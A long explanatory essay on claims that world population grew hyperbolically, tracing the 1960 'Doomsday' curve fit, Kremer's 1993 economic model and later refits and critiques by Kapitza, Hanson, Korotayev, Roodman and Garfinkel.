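# Michael Kremer and the claim that world population grew hyperbolically

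## 1960: the formula that put infinite population in November 2026

The world had somewhere around two hundred million people at the time of Christ and about three billion in 1960. Most of the increase came late, both because there were more parents to have children and because the percentage growth rate kept rising. The claim that population grew hyperbolically means that this rate rose in proportion to the number of people alive. A curve that follows this rule reaches infinity at a finite date.

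The economist Michael Kremer gave the claim its best-known explanation in 1993, with a model in which more people produce more ideas and better technology supports more people. He cited earlier researchers who had seen the same pattern. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) fitted a curve to nearly two thousand years of population estimates and found that it became infinite late in 2026. They published the result in *Doomsday*, a five-page article in *Science*. All three worked in the electrical engineering department of the University of Illinois. Heinz von Foerster, the senior author, was a physicist from Vienna and a leader in cybernetics, the study of how systems regulate themselves. He had recently written about populations of dividing cells, which is probably why he and his coauthors called people "elements".

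### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

Exponential growth is growth at a constant percentage rate, so the doubling time is fixed. A population of one million that doubles every century reaches two million after 100 years, four million after 200, and about a billion after 1,000. The curve gets very steep, but the population is finite at every date.

If the doubling time halves with each doubling, a population that takes 100 years to go from one million to two million takes 50 years to reach four million, 25 to reach eight million, and 12½ to reach sixteen million. The sum of these intervals approaches 200 years but never passes it, so an unlimited number of doublings fits in before year 200, when the curve goes to infinity. This is hyperbolic growth, in which the percentage growth rate rises in proportion to the population. In the example it is 0.5 percent a year at one million people, 1 percent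 at two million and 2 percent at four million. The year in which such a curve becomes infinite is called its singularity date. It is a property of the equation, and one can calculate it without believing that the population will become infinite.

In the example, the population after t years, in millions, is 200 / (200 − t). One divided by that is (200 − t) / 200, a straight line that falls to zero at year 200. In *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, Yakovenko (2025) recommends plotting one divided by the population against time, as the simplest test for a hyperbola, and checking whether the points lie on a straight line. Physicists routinely do this with quantities that go to infinity, but he knew of no demographer who had.

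### From crowding to coalitions

Von Foerster and colleagues began in what they called paradise, with unlimited food, no hazards, and no members of the population getting in one another's way. Each member then has a fixed rate of giving birth and a fixed rate of dying. Subtract deaths from births and the result is a constant, a, which the authors named productivity:

dN/dt = aN

Here N is the number of people and dN/dt the number added per year. With a constant, the solution is exponential growth.

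Outside paradise, the value of a depends on circumstances, and it is usually assumed to fall with crowding. The simplest version is a = a₀ − a₁N. Growth is close to exponential while N is small, slows as N rises, and stops when N reaches a₀/a₁. This gives the logistic curve, an S shape with a ceiling. The curve fits fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in dishes reasonably well, but it had done badly with people. The biologist Raymond Pearl and others had forecast one ceiling after another for humanity. *Ecology of the Anthropocene signals hope for consciously managing the planetary ecosystem* recounts that population passed each one without a pause.

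The 1960 article reverses the sign of the effect. Flies in a bottle cannot confer; they compete for what is there, in something close to a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is another's loss. People can communicate, so they can form coalitions, and the coalitions can merge until the whole population is in effect a single player in a two-person game against nature. A bigger coalition might be more versatile. Natural hazards would then do less damage, and living conditions would improve as numbers rose. For evidence von Foerster and colleagues pointed to the build-up of social organisation over history, the growth of cities and the spread of mass communication. Since productivity reflects the standard of living "in a sense", they supposed that it too rises with numbers:

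a = a₀N^(1/k)

The data would settle k, which they expected to be near 1. Putting this expression into the growth equation and integrating gives

N = K / (t₀ − t)^k

where K is a constant and t₀ is the singularity date, which the authors called doomsday. If k is exactly 1, the growth rate is proportional to the population, and the curve is the hyperbola of the example above.

This is a thin argument for so strong a conclusion. The 1960 paper goes from coalitions to living standards to the surplus of births over deaths without measuring either link, though it does call the hypothesis tentative. The argument also has a historical problem. Korotayev, in *Globalization and Mathematical Modeling of Global Evolution*, accepts the curve but asks whether the peoples of Central Asia, Tasmania, Hawaii and the Kalahari were in communication with one another between 1 and 1500 CE. They plainly were not,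 and he thinks this is a good part of why social scientists dismissed this work as physicists' adventures in demography. A good fit to the data would be evidence for the curve, but it would be evidence for coalitions only so far as no other mechanism yields the same curve, and Kremer's does.

### The fit

For data the authors collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ onwards, drawing on reference works such as the *Encyclopedia Americana* and the *World Almanac*, and threw out figures that seemed merely to copy one another. The series runs to 1958, though a note adds that the calculations left that year out. They then used least squares, the standard method of choosing the constants that make the total squared error smallest, and got

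N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (t₀ − t)^0.990, with t₀ = 2026.87 ± 5.50 years

The exponent has a margin of error of ±0.009, so it is barely distinguishable from 1. The estimates have a root mean square deviation from the curve of about 7 percent.

In this formula the number of years left until t₀ sets everything else. The growth rate is 0.99 divided by the years left. The doubling time is the years left multiplied by 1 − 2^(−1/0.99), which comes to 0.503, or about half. (The article has 0.445 for this coefficient. That does not follow from the authors' own equation and looks like a slip.) Worked out for a few dates, the formula gives:

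| Year | Years left | Population | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,026 | 95 million | 0.05% | 1,020 years |
| 1000 | 1,027 | 187 million | 0.10% | 517 years |
| 1800 | 227 | 833 million | 0.44% | 114 years |
| 1960 | 67 | 2.8 billion | 1.5% | 34 years |
| 2025 | 1.9 | 96 billion | 53% | 11 months |

The last row shows that population could not follow the curve all the way to November 2026. For a population to double in eleven months, every woman and girl alive would need to have two babies.

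The early rows have a different weakness. Yakovenko repeated the exercise with current reconstructions of population from 10,000 BCE to 2023. He also found a hyperbola, with a singularity in 2030, well inside the 1960 error band, but it fits only from about 1700. Before then, population followed a much flatter curve, which implies about 190 million people in year 1, twice what the 1960 formula gives. The yearly increase roughly quadrupled when growth switched from one curve to the other. On these figures, the three engineers had the date nearly right but greatly overstated how long population had followed a hyperbola. They could not have detected this from the 7 percent scatter around their 24 almanac figures, because the figures for the early centuries were themselves rough guesses.

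Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot had another argument for trusting the extrapolation. They wrote that Charlemagne, given the formula and whatever he could have known about the world's population, could have predicted the date of doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They described the calculations as simple and did not print them. The argument is weak evidence of foresight in any case, because it assumes Charlemagne already had the form of the equation, which was the hard part to work out.

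Von Foerster and colleagues also remarked that a reader in 1960 had to extrapolate only 4 percent beyond the last observation. That is true in calendar years counted from the birth of Christ, but under the formula, population doubles about five times between year 1 and 1960 and an unlimited number of times between 1960 and November 2026. For fun, they also ran the formula backwards, which gave 200,000 people a million years ago and a single person 200 billion years ago, about eight times the age that astronomers then gave the universe.

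### How seriously they meant the date

The article's full title names a day, Friday, 13 November 2026, which the fit partly supports. The fitted date is 2026.87, and 0.87 of 365 days is 317 and a half; the 317th day of 2026 is 13 November. But a figure with two decimals covers nearly four days, here from the evening of the 12th to the morning of the 16th. That window included a Friday the thirteenth that was also von Foerster's birthday. A date picked at random would land that close to a given birthday about one time in a hundred, so either the match was luck or the authors nudged the result slightly through their choice of data. Either way, the error band runs from the spring of 2021 to the spring of 2032, which is too wide to identify the year, much less the day.

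On the day itself, *Newsweek* published Gibbs's *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (2026). In it, Joel Cohen, a mathematical biologist at Rockefeller University, said of the date, "It was a joke." He pointed to the margin of error of five and a half years in the 1960 article's equations. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that he also doubted the authors expected humanity to end. He thought that most readers get lost in the mathematics, and that the fixed date and the talk of a squeeze drew attention to the analysis.

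Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D.*, published that same November, said that von Foerster did not really believe population would become infinite in 66 years and was using the equation to draw attention to a real danger. Other coverage simply presented the date as doomsday, as in Science News' *Humanity to Annihilate Itself on Nov. 13, 2026* (1960). A few years later, the date was being used for a different prediction. In The Press' *‘Doomsday’* (1966), a New Zealand news item, a scientist named Robert White-Stevens gave 13 November 2026 as the day on which population would reach 50 billion, rather than infinity.

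Von Foerster did little to clear this up. Umpleby, in *Papers on World Population*, lists letters about the article that *Science* ran in 1961 and a further piece by von Foerster and his two co-authors in April 1962. MacEachern (2026), in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, went through von Foerster's papers and found that he had trained as a magician and never broke character. In an early version of the article humanity would "choke" to death, while in the published one our great-great-grandchildren are "squeezed". When *Science* forwarded a letter it planned to print, von Foerster took it for an attack and wrote a withering rebuttal, then learned that the letter was a joke and had to rewrite his answer in a hurry.

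Luis Rocha, whose early career von Foerster supported, once asked him what the article was for. Rocha recounts the answer in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation* (2026), a reply to Javier Birchenall's assessment in *Science* that autumn, which Rocha thought missed the tongue-in-cheek side. By his account, von Foerster wanted to show that a model with fixed growth rates was hopeless, and that humanity should control its population before the limits of a finite planet did. Cohen and Rocha agree that the day was a joke, but Rocha adds that the infinity was there to make a case for population control. His account rests on a remembered conversation, but the last page of the article also makes that case. Rocha calls the means of control a "people-stat", though the article uses the word for a mechanism that people set up themselves.

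### The peoplo-stat

The 1960 paper presents a mock quarrel between optimists, who trust technology to feed any number of people, and pessimists, who expect hunger. Von Foerster and colleagues sided with the optimists. They argued that technology had kept up with population for a hundred generations and would do so for three more, so population would grow out of control. Since hunger would not stop the growth, they argued, people would have to stop it themselves with a "peoplo-stat" (their spelling), a thermostat for population.

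In the growth equation, population holds steady when a is zero, meaning that the birth rate equals the death rate, which is one divided by the average life span. Nobody was proposing shorter lives, so the control had to act on births. In 1960 this meant cutting the birth rate by about half, or the average family to a little over two children. The authors considered the level at which population settled less important than the difficulty of holding it at any level. Delay would make the task harder, because the gap between births and deaths was widening.

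Cohen's other complaint to Gibbs was that von Foerster had not allowed for people choosing to have fewer children. The equation has no term for such a choice, but the complaint is less fair to the article as a whole, because von Foerster and his co-authors recommended smaller families on its last page. They expected this to require a control mechanism and did not foresee that couples would choose smaller families largely on their own.

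Von Foerster and his co-authors were vague about how population would be controlled. They listed ideas then in circulation, including legislation, heavy taxes on families with more than two children, the loss of tax deductions, and emigration into space, though they regretted that nobody could give the travellers a re-entry permit. *Time* reported that von Foerster himself preferred the taxes and noted that he had three children. MacEachern asks whether von Foerster's group meant birth control or coercion, since some advocates of population control in 1960 wanted to license childbirth. The best evidence he found is von Foerster's correspondence with a pregnant housewife in Nova Scotia who already had two teenagers. She had read about the article in *Time* and wrote to him that women allowed to have only the children they wanted would soon solve the problem. He replied that he agreed with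 all of it and promised her what help he could give within his "own microscopic radius of action".

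## 1993: Kremer's economic explanation of the same curve

In 1960, von Foerster and his co-authors fitted a curve to world population and explained it in terms of coalitions, but they never tested that explanation. Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* explained the same curve with a model built on ideas that economists already used. Kremer remarked that the earlier authors were engineers who had posited an equation without an economic model, and that they had predicted infinite population "presumably in jest".

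### The model

Kremer begins with production. Total output is

Y = A p^α T^(1−α)

where A is the level of technology, p is population and T is land. The exponent α is labour's share of output. Kremer considers one-third a generous estimate of land's share, which puts α at about two-thirds. The amount of land is fixed, so he sets T to 1, and income per person becomes

y = A / p^(1−α)

If technology stands still, more people means less income for each, because each has less land to work.

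Next comes the Malthusian assumption, that better technology produces more people and not lasting higher income. Population grows when income is above some steady level ȳ and shrinks when income is below it. In the simple model this happens instantly, so income is always ȳ, and each level of technology supports exactly one population:

p = (A/ȳ)^(1/(1−α))

With α at two-thirds, the exponent 1/(1−α) is 3. An invention that raises A by 10 percent therefore raises the population by 33 percent (1.1 cubed is 1.331) and leaves everyone as poor as before. The growth rate of population is 1/(1−α) times that of technology, or three times in this case.

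What remains is to say where technology comes from. Kremer relies on nonrivalry, the property of an idea that any number of people can use it at no extra cost of invention. Someone has to invent the plough only once, whether a thousand farmers use it or a billion. Suppose that each person has the same chance of inventing something however many others there are, and that each invention improves technology by a given percentage. Twice as many people then produce twice as many improvements, and everyone gets the use of all of them. The growth rate of technology is g p, where g is research productivity per person. Multiply by 1/(1−α) and the result is

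growth rate of population = g p / (1−α)

This is the 1960 equation with its exponent at exactly 1. From a starting population p₀, the curve becomes infinite after (1−α)/(g p₀) years.

Ideas cross borders, so Kremer's argument does not imply that populous countries should grow fastest. He gives the example of Belgium, which had fewer people than Zaire but used technology from all over the world. The argument also largely holds if poor people invent less than rich ones. A baby boom that lowered incomes would reduce total invention only if each person's chance of inventing something rose faster than the cube of income. Even then, a larger population would still produce more inventions over the long run, because under the Malthusian assumption income stays steady while population rises.

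### What Kremer borrowed and what he added

Kremer took the proportionality between population and its growth rate from the 1960 article, along with the idea of testing it on long population series. The economists Simon Kuznets and Julian Simon had argued that a larger population contains more potential inventors. Two other economists, Kenneth Arrow and Paul Romer, had pointed out that the cost of an invention does not depend on how many people use it.

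The closest predecessor was the demographer Ronald Lee, who in 1988 combined the two halves, technology limiting population and population driving technology, in a single model. Lee used Ester Boserup's argument that people adopt new methods when crowding forces them to. Kremer thought this was hard to reconcile with history, because rising incomes should then have made people try less hard to invent, yet for most of history incomes and the pace of invention rose together. The economist David Roodman, who reviewed this literature for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, points out in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020) that Lee's equations produce growth that keeps accelerating but never reaches infinity; Kremer's version restored the singularity.

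Kremer's new contributions were a derivation of the 1960 equation from growth theory, a population series reaching back a million years, and two statistical tests. He also addressed the possibility that technology might have accelerated by itself, with population following. For this he used a more general equation from the economist Charles Jones, in which the yearly addition to technology is g p A^φ. The exponent φ measures how much existing technology, A, helps people make more of it, and is 1 in the simple model. If φ is 0, each invention adds a fixed amount rather than a fixed percentage, and population growth is proportional to p^(2/3) instead of p.

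Without population in it, Jones's equation reproduces the hyperbola only if φ is about 4. A doubling of technology would then make technology grow eight times as fast. Technology roughly doubled in the decades after the Second World War without any such acceleration. Kremer admitted that φ could have been near 4 for most of history and dropped below 1 recently, but he rightly found this contrived.

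### A million years in one regression

For the first test Kremer cut the time from one million BCE to 1990 into 37 periods. He compared the population at the start of each with the average growth rate until the next estimate. If technology had advanced at its own pace regardless of population, the points should have scattered around a flat line. They rose steeply:

growth in percent per year = 0.524 × population in billions

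The slope has a standard error of 0.026, and the intercept is practically zero, as the model requires. The line accounts for 92% of the variation in growth rates (R² = 0.92). This regression gives the 1970s the same weight as the 275,000 years after 300,000 BCE. When Kremer gave longer periods more weight, the slope hardly changed (0.504), but R² fell to 0.62. He got similar slopes from two other compilations of world population and a higher one, 0.816, from a third with only five data points.

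Kremer's slope agrees surprisingly well with von Foerster's 1960 formula. At a population of one billion, the formula implies growth of 0.525 percent a year, and Kremer's slope implies 0.524 percent. At the 1990 population of 5.33 billion, Kremer's slope implies growth of 2.8 percent a year and an infinite population 35.8 years later, in about 2025.8, roughly a year before the date the 1960 formula gives.

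This is much weaker confirmation than it looks. Both data sets describe the same history, and for the centuries before modern censuses they rely on the same few guesses. According to Roodman, compilers of population figures have copied and adjusted one another's work until their world totals rarely differ by more than 30 percent. The date of infinity also depends on the starting year. Applying the same slope to the 900 million people of 1800 gives 2012, while applying it to the 170 million of the year 1 gives the 1120s. Plagues and wars explain part of the delay, but an error of nine hundred years means the line fits the early centuries poorly.

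### Regions that the sea cut off

Several theories could explain the single history of world population, so Kremer looked for regions with separate histories. Around 10,000 BCE, melting ice caps raised the seas and flooded the land bridges between the Old World, the Americas, mainland Australia, Tasmania and the smaller Flinders Island nearby. If these regions began with similar technology and population density, the larger ones had more inventors and should have been technologically ahead by 1500.

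The regions' levels of technology ranked in the same order as their land areas. The Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, with their farming, cities and calendars, and then by the hunter-gatherers of Australia. The Tasmanians came next. They lacked the boomerang, the spear-thrower and stone tools with handles, and had lost the ability to make bone tools. The last inhabitants of Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. If population had no effect on technology, the chance of the four inhabited regions ranking in this order would be 1 in 24, or 1 in 120 with Flinders Island included.

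Kremer also used the model to predict each region's population density in 1500. He started every region at 0.031 people per square kilometre and chose the growth coefficient, g/(1−α), that made the prediction for the Old World match its actual density.

| Region | Land, million km² | People per km², about 1500 | Kremer's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 (fitted) |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
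| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |

The prediction that the populations of Australia and Tasmania would stay near their starting levels is a success, but the one for the Americas is too low by a factor of six. The coefficient that fits the Old World, 3.35 percent growth per billion people, is about six times the slope of the long regression. With the regression's slope, the Old World would have had some three million people in 1500, whereas McEvedy and Jones, whose atlas supplied most of Kremer's figures, estimate 407 million.

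Kremer blamed some of this on his inputs. Some estimates put the world's population in 10,000 BCE at 10 million instead of 4 million. Using the larger figure and counting sub-Saharan Africa as a separate region raises the American prediction to about 0.2. Treating the whole world as one region with that larger population lowers the coefficient to 0.85, not far from 0.524. Kremer also acknowledged that the simple research equation might be wrong.

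I would put more weight on the ranking than on the densities, but it covers only four or five regions, and land area brings advantages besides more inventors. A bigger landmass has more wild plants and animals to domesticate, for instance, which could produce the same ranking even if the number of inventors made no difference.

### How much the early figures can bear

Kremer took all his population figures for 10,000 BCE to 1900 from Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's *Atlas of World Population History* (1978). For dates after 200 BCE, McEvedy and Jones added up regional estimates based mainly on historical sources such as Roman and Chinese censuses. For earlier dates they had only archaeology and anthropology. They defended their figures while admitting to some guesswork, writing that "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often" (quoted in Roodman's *Modeling the Human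 Trajectory*, 2020).

Kremer argued that errors in the population data should make his result harder to find. If an estimate is too low by chance, the growth that follows it looks too fast, so random errors make small populations seem to grow quickly, the opposite of what he found. A shared preconception among the compilers would be more serious, but as far as he could tell, McEvedy and Jones believed in bursts of growth followed by plateaus, which is not his model. His argument addresses random error better than guesswork, because McEvedy and Jones often inferred a region's population from their view of its economy, and errors of that kind need not cancel out.

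In September 2020, the researcher Ben Garfinkel tried to trace the figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* and concluded that they ultimately came from one speculative paragraph in a much older book. He did not dispute that growth sped up around the Industrial Revolution, but every theory of that revolution has to explain the speed-up, so it does not favour Kremer's over the others. Kremer's distinctive claim is that growth had been accelerating for thousands of years beforehand, and Garfinkel found next to no reliable evidence for it. A one-off change in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution would fit the evidence at least as well.

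Kremer had partly anticipated this. He began with the earliest periods and added later ones one at a time to see when the link between population and growth became statistically significant. With long periods weighted more heavily, it was significant from 4000 BCE onwards. Without the weights, it lost significance as the Roman Empire began to decline in the second century and regained it in 1000 and 1100. It lost significance again with the Mongol conquests and the Black Death, and once more for 1600 to 1650, when the Thirty Years' War coincided with the fall of the Ming dynasty. A test on data ending in 1960 also found a break in the relationship at 1800.

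Kremer answered that the trend is clear over long periods, and gave average growth of 0.037 percent a year from 10,000 BCE to the year 1 and 0.073 percent from then to 1600. Growth did accelerate, but by much less than it would have if the growth rate were proportional to population. The table below averages his population figures over such periods and compares actual growth with the growth implied by his slope of 0.524.

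| Period | Average population | Actual growth per year | Growth on Kremer's line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300,000–10,000 BCE | 2 million | 0.0005% | 0.001% |
| 10,000 BCE–1 CE | 20 million | 0.037% | 0.011% |
| 1–1600 | 270 million | 0.073% | 0.14% |
| 1600–1800 | 650 million | 0.25% | 0.34% |
| 1800–1900 | 1.2 billion | 0.59% | 0.63% |
| 1900–1960 | 2.1 billion | 1.0% | 1.1% |

The line roughly fits the data over the whole range, with population rising about a thousandfold from the first row to the last and the growth rate about two-thousandfold. But between the second row and the third, population becomes thirteen times larger while the growth rate only doubles. The close fit begins around 1800. The high R² also comes from the period after 1800, because earlier growth rates were so small that even large proportional errors hardly affect it.

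Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who replied to Garfinkel's post, tried to defend the early acceleration. If the world's population grew fivefold between the year 1 and 1700, the same pace over the previous ten thousand years would have produced a 13,000-fold increase. Nobody believes that (the estimates Kremer used imply about 40-fold), so growth must have been slower in the earlier period. But if the figure for the year 1 is too low, and growth up to 1500 was only twofold, the same calculation gives a hundredfold increase, which is quite possible. Christiano accepted that the data for the year 1 were probably too noisy to settle the question, but he still thought continuous acceleration was more likely, because it needs fewer assumptions than a series of separate jumps.

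Garfinkel also doubted the mechanism. Based on his reading about China between 200 and 1800, he thought new crops and reclaimed land mattered more than better tools or methods, and Kremer's simple model holds land fixed. The Industrial Revolution happened in Britain, which had perhaps a thirtieth of China's population. Kremer can reply that research productivity differs from place to place and averages out over time, but then population explains rather little about when and where growth took off.

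### One, or merely more than zero

Roodman's main reply to Garfinkel concerned the exponent. If the growth rate of population p is s p^B, where s is a constant, growth is exponential when B is 0 and strictly hyperbolic when B is 1. Garfinkel had concentrated on whether B is 1. Roodman commented on the post that this hardly matters, because any B above 0 still sends the curve to infinity at a finite date. The time left is 1 divided by the product of B and the current growth rate. With growth at 2 percent a year, that is 50 years if B is 1 and 91 years if B is 0.55. Garfinkel called the criticism completely valid.

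Kremer's estimate of B was 1.03, and his other versions ran from 0.91 to 1.43. He advised treating these estimates with some skepticism. Roodman thought the method inconsistent because a shock such as a plague changes the population from which all later growth starts, but Kremer's regression treats each period's error as independent. Using a model that carries shocks forward, Roodman estimated B at 0.558 for population, with a standard error of 0.068. The data may explain some of the difference, since his series starts in 10,000 BCE and runs to 2019, which includes half a century of slowing growth. In Jones's version of the research equation, with α at two-thirds, a B of 0.558 implies a φ of about −0.3. This means that inventions become somewhat harder to make as technology accumulates, but Kremer's mechanism would still work.

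This does not show that B was above 0 before industrialization. When Garfinkel fitted the same equation to population up to 1700, he got a range for B of roughly −0.2 to 0.5, which includes 0 (exponential growth) and ends just below Roodman's estimate. He put little weight on this result, given the quality of the data. Roodman's tests firmly reject exponential growth, but they use the whole series, including the modern centuries, and they reject a single constant growth rate for all of history, not Garfinkel's alternative, in which the rate jumped.

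Roodman ran a fairer test of that on world product, the world's total economic output. He fitted his model to the figures up to 1700 and simulated many possible continuations. Actual output in 1820 was higher than in about 95 percent of them. He repeated the test for 1870 and 1913, each time using all the earlier data, and output was again above the 90th percentile. Roodman took this as strong evidence that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past. Yakovenko's 2025 refit of population also suggests a break, since its hyperbola begins only around 1700.

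## 1996 to 2006: Kapitza, Hanson and Korotayev refit the long record

Kremer's simple model, like the 1960 formula, ends in an infinite population. Other researchers went back to the long record and dealt with that infinity in different ways. Sergei Kapitza, a physicist in Moscow, added a constant that removes the infinity. The American economist Robin Hanson replaced the hyperbola with a few long periods of steady growth. Andrey Korotayev, a Russian anthropologist and historian, kept the hyperbola and extended it from population to income.

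### Kapitza's S-shaped curve

Kapitza (1992), in *A mathematical model for global population growth*, described population growth as self-similar, meaning that it has no time scale of its own. On a hyperbola, halving the number of years left until the singularity date always doubles the population, whether 2,000 years are left or 20. Exponential growth is not self-similar, because it has a fixed doubling time. His growth law is the one Kremer derived a year later, written for the yearly increase instead of the percentage rate:

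dN/dT = N² / C

Here N is population, T is the year and C is a constant. The same squared term appears in chemistry, in reactions where two molecules have to meet, because the number of possible pairs rises with the square of the number of molecules. Kapitza did not specify what people do when they meet. He thought the law summed up every economic, social and biological influence on growth, and he did not try to separate them.

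He argued that the law breaks down near the singularity date because it ignores the length of a human life. Another way to write the yearly increase of a hyperbola is C/(T₁ − T)², where T₁ is the singularity date. To correct for this, he added a time constant, τ:

dN/dT = C / ((T₁ − T)² + τ²)

N = (C/τ) arccot((T₁ − T)/τ)

Kapitza's preferred fit, from 1996, has C at 186 billion, T₁ at 2007 and τ at 42 years. In 1800, 207 years before T₁, τ² makes the denominator only 4 percent larger, so the curve is close to the old hyperbola. In 2007 the denominator is just τ², and the yearly increase peaks at C/τ², or 105 million people. The yearly increase then falls at the same pace as it rose, and population levels off at πC/τ, about 14 billion, compared with 15 billion in the 1992 version.

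Kapitza also applied the 42 years to the beginning of human history. He assumed that the early population never grew more slowly than one hominid every 42 years. With that assumption, his equation starts 4.4 million years ago, close to the date anthropologists gave for the split between hominids and apes.

Growth stops in this model because of where Kapitza put τ in the equation. He knew by then that growth had risen and fallen in one country after another, so the levelling-off is less of a discovery than it looks. A limit on how fast people can reproduce would not by itself stop growth, because it caps the percentage growth rate, and a capped rate gives exponential growth. The data also did little to narrow down the ceiling. Kapitza tried several values of τ, which gave ceilings from 10 to 25 billion but 1990 populations that differed by only about 3 percent. In his preferred curve, the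 growth rate peaks at 1.7 percent in 1989, but the United Nations figures he printed beside it imply a peak of about 2.1 percent in the late 1960s.

Kapitza also claimed that the slowdown came from within the population system and not from a shortage of resources. He noted that 2 or 3 percent of the people in advanced countries could feed the rest, and that by one estimate the world could already feed 20 to 25 billion. India had thirty times as many people as Argentina on slightly more land. This is decent evidence that hunger was not stopping growth in the 1990s, but it does not identify what was. Kapitza's claim also conflicts with Kremer's Malthusian assumption that land and technology limited population for nearly all of history. Korotayev (2005), in *A Compact Macromodel of World System Evolution*, called Kapitza's model compact but complained, fairly, that it gave no mechanism.

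### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson (1998) modelled world product instead of population in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, a working paper he revised until the end of 2000. For most of history new abilities produced more people, so population measured them well enough, but in the last century or two they have mostly produced higher incomes. According to Roodman, Hanson was the first to study output over such a long period.

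Hanson called the simple hyperbolas "infamous warnings" against taking a model too literally, because they had predicted an infinite population early in the twenty-first century. The best hyperbola he could fit to his own data on world product also went to infinity, in 2004, only four years after the May 2000 revision, and it missed the data by 10 percent on average.

He proposed instead that history consists of a few growth modes, long periods in which world product grows at a roughly constant exponential rate. In his first model, world product is the sum of four exponentials. A fast-growing sector starts out tiny inside the old economy and keeps its own pace until it is the larger part, at which point the whole economy grows at the new rate. The second model has three exponentials and joins each pair, x and y, with a formula that economists call constant elasticity of substitution:

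(xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a)

When a is 1, this is the plain sum. A larger a makes the changeover sharper, and a value near 0 makes it very slow.

| Mode | Doubling time, plain sum | Dominant from | Doubling time, second model | Dominant from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2 million BCE | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BCE | 909 years | 4856 BCE |
| (unnamed) | 58 years | 1730 | – | – |
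| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years | 2020 |

The unnamed mode seems to be needed only because the shift from farming to industry was too gradual for a plain sum to fit. The second model handles that shift with an a of 0.094, compared with 2.4 for the shift from hunting to farming. Hanson interpreted this to mean that farming and hunting competed for land and labour, so one replaced the other, whereas farming and industry helped each other. He suggested that faster modes did not come sooner because each becomes possible only once the economy is large enough, or because people in a larger economy make more attempts to find one. The second suggestion is close to Kremer's argument about inventors, applied to a few huge inventions.

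These models differ from the data by 1.8 and 1.7 percent on average, far less than the hyperbola does. But each has eight adjustable constants and a hyperbola has only two or three, so we would expect them to fit more closely. An error under 2 percent is also much smaller than the uncertainty in the early figures.

Hanson then estimated how fast a further growth mode might be. In the second model, farming grew about 240 times as fast as hunting, and industry about 150 times as fast as farming. Hunting had outpaced the growth of animal brains, which doubled in size every 34 million years, by a similar factor. Dividing industry's doubling time of 6.3 years by any of these factors gives a next doubling time of between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. The plain-sum model gives a range from about two and a half weeks to four years. Hanson wrote of a doubling time of days in the abstract of a later version,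 and of a month or less in the blog post *Testing My Growth Model*. The second model's estimates for the date of the change ranged from 1976, which had already passed, to 2120.

This is a lot to infer from three transitions, one of which requires comparing an economy with the size of brains. Hanson did run a useful check by fitting both models to data that ended in 1900. The plain sum predicted that output would grow 35-fold over the next century, close to the 37-fold growth in his series. The second model, which he preferred and used for the forecast of weeks, predicted only 22-fold growth. It also implies that growth should have risen from about 5 percent a year in 2000 to 5.5 percent in 2020, but Roodman describes growth in recent decades as stable.

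### Where the output figures came from

Nobody measured world product before the nineteenth century. Hanson took his series from the economic historian Brad De Long, who had built it in 1998 from population figures. According to an essay at Equitable Growth, world population grew faster when income per person was higher from the early nineteenth century until about the Second World War. De Long assumed that the same linear relationship held earlier. He used population growth rates to estimate income per person, then multiplied by population to get output.

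From 10,000 BCE onward, Hanson used De Long's population figures, which were the ones Kremer had taken from McEvedy and Jones. Hanson's modes and Kremer's line are therefore fitted to largely the same data, and agreement between them would not be independent confirmation. For earlier dates, Hanson replaced De Long's figures with two newer estimates, 10,000 people two million years ago and half a million around 750,000 BCE. The geneticists and anthropologists who made the first estimate had said only that they could not reject exponential growth over this period. The hunting mode, the longest of all, is therefore a curve fitted to these two estimates and the start of the farming data.

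### Korotayev's two equations

Korotayev first published his model of population and income in a 2006 book with Artemy Malkov and Daria Khaltourina. Korotayev and Malkov (2012), in *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth*, derive it from Kremer's simple model by relaxing one assumption, that population adjusts instantly and so keeps income at its steady level. In Korotayev's model, population takes time to respond, so people keep a surplus for as long as technology keeps improving.

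Let m be the income per person at which population neither grows nor shrinks, and S the surplus above it. Population grows at the rate aS. If technology improves at a steady rate r, population ends up growing at r/(1−α), as in Kremer's model, and this requires a surplus of r/((1−α)a). Faster technical progress therefore means a larger lasting surplus. Since Kremer made r proportional to population, the surplus should be proportional to population too. Korotayev and Malkov condense this into two equations, with a third for world product, G:

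dN/dt = aSN

dS/dt = bSN

G = mN + SN

If S is a constant k times N, the first equation becomes dN/dt = akN², which is Kapitza's law and gives a hyperbola for population. The world's surplus output, SN, is then kN², so it follows a squared hyperbola, with (t₀ − t)² in the denominator.

Korotayev and Malkov tested this on the estimates of the economic historian Angus Maddison for the years 1 to 1973. For world product in billions of 1990 dollars, the best squared hyperbola was

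G = 17,355,487 / (2005.56 − t)²

The curve for world GDP has an R² of 0.9986 and a singularity date of 2005.56, or 23 July 2005. Korotayev and his coauthors joked that von Foerster could have announced an economic doomsday for that Saturday. For population, a simple hyperbola with a singularity date of 2014 has an R² of 0.9991.

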